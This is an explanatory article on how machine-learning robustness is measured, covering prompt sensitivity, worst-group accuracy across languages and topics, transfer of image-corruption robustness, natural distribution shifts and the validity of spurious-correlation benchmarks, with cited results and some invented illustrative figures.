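Sensitivity also depends on the task. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compares factual questions with questions about values and political beliefs. The type of prompt had a statistically significant effect for every combination of model and dataset. With many questions, even a small effect can be significant, so some of these effects may not matter in practice. Still, the result is a reason not to give each model a single robustness score for every use.

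### Groups when anyone can be a user

A general-purpose chatbot can receive any request from anyone, so its testers cannot list every group of requests the way a hospital can list the age groups of its patients. Rabanser and colleagues point out that classical reliability engineering assumes a known distribution of demands, which agents do not have. Average accuracy then depends on the mixture of requests the testers chose, and worst-group accuracy (WGA) depends on which groups they listed.

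Testers can group requests by traits of the user, such as language, dialect or age, or by traits of the request, such as its subject or the tools it needs. Groups based on requests are often easier to use because testers don't need personal information. *ReliabilityBench*, for example, has four subject areas. With ReAct and no faults, agents succeeded in 100% of scheduling runs, 91.7% of support runs, 87.5% of travel runs and 87.5% of shopping runs. The simple mean of the four areas is 91.7%, and the worst-group accuracy is 87.5%.

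Requiring two successes in a row lowers the WGA to 75%. These percentages would fit one failed run out of 8 or 12 in each of the three weaker areas, although those counts do not match the stated five tasks per area. The percentages are too uncertain to show which area is hardest.

Testers can treat language as a perturbation by translating, say, 500 English questions into Spanish and comparing each answer with its English counterpart, which isolates the effect of language. They can instead treat it as a group by collecting questions from Spanish speakers, which also captures differences in subject, spelling and style. The second test is closer to actual use, but a low score could have several causes. Testers face the same choice with dialects, and a model that rewrites standard English into a dialect may produce text that no speaker would write.

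Suppose a company tests a support chatbot in three languages, using real requests and paraphrases by native speakers. The figures are invented:

| | Share of requests | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, paraphrased | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 92% | 90% | 0.98 |
| Spanish | 15% | 88% | 84% | 0.95 |
| Yoruba | 5% | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
| All requests | 100% | 89.8% | 86.7% | 0.97 |

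Paraphrasing the requests makes little difference overall, with a ratio of 0.97, but accuracy for Yoruba speakers falls by 18 points. Worst-group accuracy is 60% on the original requests and 42% on the paraphrases.

The company should also have an "other" group for requests in any other language, and sample from it regularly. Otherwise, no score would cover requests in Hausa, for example. If one language becomes common in that group, the company can give it its own row in the next test.

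Different models are sensitive to the wording of largely different requests. Cao and colleagues compared pairs of models and found that, on average across all their models, the requests on which both were sensitive made up less than a fifth of those on which at least one was. A group defined by one model's sensitivity to wording would therefore be an unfair test for comparing that model with another.

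Testing every combination of language and task type quickly becomes expensive. Twenty languages and ten task types make 200 groups. At 200 requests per group, testers need 40,000 requests, and running each one in its original wording and five paraphrases takes 240,000 runs. These would cost roughly $5,000 at about two cents a run, the cost of GPT-4o in *ReliabilityBench*. Paying native speakers to write and check the requests would cost far more, so most testers will have to start with the languages and tasks where a wrong answer does the most harm.

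## Does a good score hold under conditions that were not declared?

In the road-sign example, model B kept nine tenths of its accuracy under the declared blur. A buyer would also want to know how well it handles raindrops on the lens, photographs from another country, and kinds of pictures that the testers never made into a group when measuring worst-group accuracy (WGA). Raindrops are another perturbation, while a new country changes the data in many ways at once. Researchers have mostly studied these three cases separately.

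### Other perturbations

Data augmentation means altering training examples at random so that a model learns to ignore the alterations. Developers who want a fair score on ImageNet-C usually leave its 15 corruptions out of the augmentation. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that leaving them out does not guarantee a fair score. They trained networks on pictures made by overlaying shifted or distorted copies of an image. None of these pictures contained motion blur, but the networks did much better on it than an ordinary network, because overlaid, shifted copies look like blur. Networks trained in the same way on colour changes did no better on motion blur than the ordinary network.

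They then measured how similar an augmentation method is to a corruption. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the average change in those numbers, f, describes an alteration. The distance from a method to a corruption is the distance to the closest alteration in a large sample from the method:

distance = the minimum over sampled alterations a of ‖f(a) − average f(corruption)‖

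The formula uses the closest alteration because a network needs only a few similar training examples to handle a corruption. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, errors under impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. They also compared 512 augmentation schemes on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found that the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions.

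If the gains come from similarity between the augmentations and the test corruptions, they should shrink on dissimilar corruptions. To test this, Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions, kept the ten that differed most from ImageNet-C, and set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 made about as many errors on both sets. They chose this procedure before looking at any augmentation method's results.

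| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 points | 1.9 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
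| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions Patch Gaussian keeps about an eighth of its gain, while AugMix keeps about 60%. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of an image, which closely resembles ImageNet-C's noise corruptions. AugMix combines many kinds of alteration and is more likely to produce something like an unseen corruption. The last row is less certain because that network came from another team and had different training settings.

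On the new corruptions, the error of five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation rose by at most 1.1 points and in three cases fell by more than two points, so the new corruptions were not simply harder. But the amount of transfer depends heavily on which corruptions the new set includes. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training, so their gains almost disappear.

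### Models trained on web images

These experiments no longer reflect current practice, because leading vision models train on huge collections of web images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection, LAION-400M, and easily found pictures with noise, blur, bad weather and compression like those in ImageNet-C. A high ImageNet-C score may therefore mean only that a model has seen such pictures before.

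A newer test uses six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or breaking it into bent vertical lines. Across 58 models, scores levelled off on ImageNet-C but varied widely on the new distortions. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers, so some large models can cope with very strange pictures, but their ImageNet-C scores would not have been a good way to identify them.

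The low scores of other models are weaker evidence that the distortions were new to them, because Li and colleagues chose distortions that models found difficult and set the highest level of distortion so that either people or a reference model could only guess. They also used a standard measure of the distance between image collections. LAION-C was about 70 from the web images and ImageNet-C about 40, which supports their claim that the distortions were new without relying on how difficult the images were.

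Familiarity with ImageNet-C's corruptions may not explain all of the benefit of web training. Orhan compared two networks with the same architecture and found that training on Instagram images lowered mean corruption error from 66.6 to 51.7. In Mintun and colleagues' experiment, the Instagram-trained network had almost the same error on ImageNet-C (38.1%) as on the dissimilar corruptions (39.2%). However, Instagram photographs may also contain effects like the new corruptions.

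### Natural changes in the data

A new set of photographs can differ from the old one in lighting, composition and objects, and nobody can list every difference. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tests whether robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness to natural ones. It evaluates 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, including corruptions, adversarial attacks and several sets of unmodified images.

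One of these sets, ImageNetV2, is an attempt to collect the ImageNet test set again. People do about equally well on both versions, but all the models were less accurate on the new one. Among 78 models with no special robustness training, accuracy on the old set predicted accuracy on the new set almost perfectly. A model can therefore do better on new photographs just because it is more accurate in general. Taori and colleagues subtract this expected benefit:

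effective robustness = accuracy on the changed data − accuracy predicted from clean accuracy

The prediction comes from a line fitted to the 78 ordinary models, on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. If the line predicts 69% accuracy on the new photographs for a model with 80% clean accuracy, and the model scores 72%, its effective robustness is 3 points. Unlike the absolute drop or the accuracy ratio, this measure compares a model with others of the same clean accuracy, but fitting the line requires testing many models.

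A training method can raise effective robustness while making a model worse. One test scored models on their worst answer among neighbouring video frames. Models trained against adversarial attacks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on this test, but such training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks by 8.5 points on average. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is accuracy on the changed data with the method minus accuracy without it. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

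Robustness to artificial perturbations was only weakly related to robustness to natural shifts. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness under corruptions, which explains about 6% of the variation, and −0.05 with effective robustness under adversarial attacks. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness, were better predictors than the average over corruptions, but training on brightness changes gave models little effective robustness on new datasets.

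Training on more varied data was the only method that helped across several natural changes, and the gains were small. In the best case, accuracy on ImageNetV2 fell by 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. Another network, trained on 300 million images, lost slightly more accuracy than expected.

The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix was an exception on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. It was 11.2 points above the line. Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness carries over when a natural change looks like the artificial one. This would explain why some studies find transfer and others don't, but they did not test it on natural data.

 

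More recent results also show that CLIP's loss of accuracy depends heavily on how the images change. *Bidirectional Prototype-Reward co-Evolution for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that one version of CLIP was 66.7% accurate on ImageNet, 60.9% on ImageNetV2 and 46.1% on sketches. It lost about 6 points on the new photographs in ImageNetV2 and 21 on sketches. It scored 74.0% on the renditions in ImageNet-R, but that score is not directly comparable with the ImageNet score because ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A fair comparison would use the same 200 classes for both.

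### Tests aimed at one cause of failure

A narrow artificial test can predict natural failures if it targets their cause. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) studied 40 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These models sometimes report an absent object because the rest of the scene suggests it.

To measure this tendency, the researchers use software to erase an object, such as a television, and leave the things that usually appear with it. They ask the model whether the picture contains a television, and then ask about an unrelated object that is also absent, such as a fork:

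reliance = error rate for the erased object − error rate for the unrelated object

Among 18 models, reliance on the scene predicted which ones reported objects that were absent from unedited photographs, even after controlling for a general tendency to answer "yes". A similar test with words pasted onto pictures predicted which models handwritten stickers would mislead in real photographs. The rank correlation was 0.93 for nine models that the researchers had not used to design the score.

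But a model's reliance on the scene is a poor predictor of its reliance on text that denies an object is there. The rank correlation between the two was −0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.76 to 0.20. Even two sets of questions about objects can produce different model rankings. The correlation between rankings on questions about random objects and questions about absent objects that the scene suggested was −0.15.

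Mohammad and Younis use reliance to predict a model's error in a new setting:

predicted error = ordinary error + reliance × share of questions where the cue misleads

Suppose model X has an ordinary error of 10% and a reliance of 40 points, while model Y has 15% and 10 points. X's predicted error is lower than Y's if the scene is misleading on 5% of questions (12% against 15.5%), but higher if the scene is misleading on half of them (30% against 20%).

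In a preregistered test where most questions were misleading, choosing a model by this formula instead of by ordinary error reduced the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8% on images from two datasets. It did not help on a third dataset, although the researchers had predicted that it would. The method also still needs 650 to 1,200 labelled examples from the new setting to calibrate the software that estimates how often the scene misleads.

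### Other groups and other benchmarks

Yang and colleagues found that methods for improving WGA helped with only some kinds of subpopulation shift. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) reanalysed those results and found that the best method often differs between benchmarks. DFR, which retrains a network's last layer, had the highest WGA on Waterbirds and the second-lowest on NICO++, another image dataset. Even the results on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly.

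Bell and colleagues propose three conditions for a valid benchmark of spurious correlations:

- Standard training produces clearly different accuracies across groups.
- Different training methods produce different WGAs.
- The benchmark ranks methods more like similar benchmarks do than like dissimilar ones.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, they measure how much of the difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They train one model normally and another with extra weight on small groups, then compare the probabilities that the two models give to the correct labels in the worst group:

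K = log(probability from the reweighted model ÷ probability from the standard model)

A high K means discouraging the shortcut helps the worst group a lot. K is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++, where the spurious correlation does not seem to be the main difficulty. This may be why methods that do well on Waterbirds can do badly on NICO++.

ImageNetBG, a test of reliance on image backgrounds, failed all three conditions. MultiNLI met the first two but failed the third, because its agreement with other benchmarks did not depend on how similar they were to it. Bell and colleagues attribute this to its use for a purpose its creators did not intend. The conditions have no fixed pass marks, so some verdicts depend on judgement. For example, the standard deviation of WGA across methods was 2.16 points on ImageNetBG, which failed, and 2.95 on MetaShift, which passed.

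They advise calculating K for one's own data, finding the valid benchmark with the closest K and using the method that did best on it. They tested this on eight datasets against choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks or over only the valid ones. Using the closest benchmark gave the best result on five datasets, including one tie, but most of the margins were small. On MetaShift, the method chosen this way scored 7.7 points lower than the one chosen by averaging over valid benchmarks. The mean WGA over the eight datasets works out at 71.8% for the closest benchmark, 72.3% for the average over valid benchmarks and 71.5% for the average over all of them.

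Using a similar benchmark is sensible, but these results are weak evidence that K alone is the right way to find one. Calculating K also requires group labels. A developer who has them could compare a few promising methods on their own data, which would be more reliable than using a ranking from another benchmark.

### When the members of a group change

A model can also fail on a group that the testers did name, if the group's members change between training and testing. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* alters the Waterbirds data to create such a change. The training pictures of waterbirds on land show only waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes, and the test pictures show only seabirds, such as gulls and puffins.

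At first, the change seemed to help. Group DRO's WGA rose from 90.6% to 91.7%. But the original dataset wrongly labels three species of landbird as waterbirds, and the researchers had corrected this in the changed version. Correcting the original as well reverses the result:

| Training method | WGA, original labels | WGA, corrected labels | WGA, corrected labels and changed species |
|---|---|---|---|
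| Group DRO | 90.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% |
| Hierarchical method | 90.8% | 95.1% | 93.7% |

Changing the species lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.4 points for group DRO and 1.4 points for the proposed method. Correcting the labels raised it by more, 3.5 and 4.3 points respectively. A tester who compared only the first and last columns would have wrongly concluded that both methods did better on unfamiliar birds.

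The hierarchical method extends group DRO by training the model to handle changes within each group. During training, it shifts the network's internal representation of each example in the direction that increases the loss, up to a distance of ε ÷ √n, where n is the group's size and ε is a setting. Small groups have a higher limit because their few training examples are less likely to represent the whole group. In the original Waterbirds data, the limit for the 56 waterbirds on land would be about eight times the limit for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

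A change in CelebA lowered scores much more. The blond men in the training data wore no glasses, while those in the test data did. WGA fell from 89.3% to 59.8% for group DRO and from 90.4% to 72.1% for the hierarchical method. These scores are imprecise because the full test set has only 180 blond men, few of whom wear glasses. The change also gave the networks a new shortcut, since the only men with glasses left in the training data were not blond. Still, a drop of almost 30 points is a good reason not to treat a group's score as a guarantee for everyone who fits its definition.

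### What a pass and a failure are worth

Defenders of declared tests can fairly reply that a blur test is not meant to predict performance in rain, in new countries or on unnamed groups. If a camera shakes in daily use, its operator needs to know how a model handles motion blur, whether or not the result predicts anything else. Taori and colleagues likewise warn against using their own findings as a reason to abandon research on corruptions or adversarial attacks. Attacks are a security problem even if resistance to them does not help with new photographs.

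A failure can also be more informative than a pass. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 models can cope with rain on the lens, and that 285 of those 300 pass a declared blur test, as do 420 of the other 700. A model that passes then has about a 40% chance of coping with rain (285 of 705), only slightly above the initial 30%, while a model that fails has about a 5% chance (15 of 295).

Training on the declared blur can remove this information. If 665 of the 700 models that cannot cope with rain now pass, 30% of the models that pass can cope with rain, the same share as before the test. The share is also 30% among the models that fail. A failure still shows that a model cannot handle the declared blur, but that matters to a buyer only if such blur occurs in use, and few users will show a model a photograph rebuilt as a mosaic.

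The greater danger is that people will shorten "robust to these 15 corruptions" to "robust". Researchers do this too. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) says data augmentation "consistently improves robustness", without saying to what. In the context of image corruptions, that is reasonable for familiar benchmarks, but Patch Gaussian's gain fell from 8.8 points to 1.1 when the corruptions changed. A buyer who sees only the shortened claim can't tell that the gain depends on which corruptions were tested.

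Testers can make this misreading less likely by putting the conditions in the headline result, for example "keeps 90% of its accuracy under motion blur of up to 2 millimetres". It also helps to withhold some perturbation families from developers and to run a small test on fresh data from where the model will be used. For the road-sign models, a few hundred photographs from the new country would be better evidence of how they will perform there than another dozen artificial corruptions.
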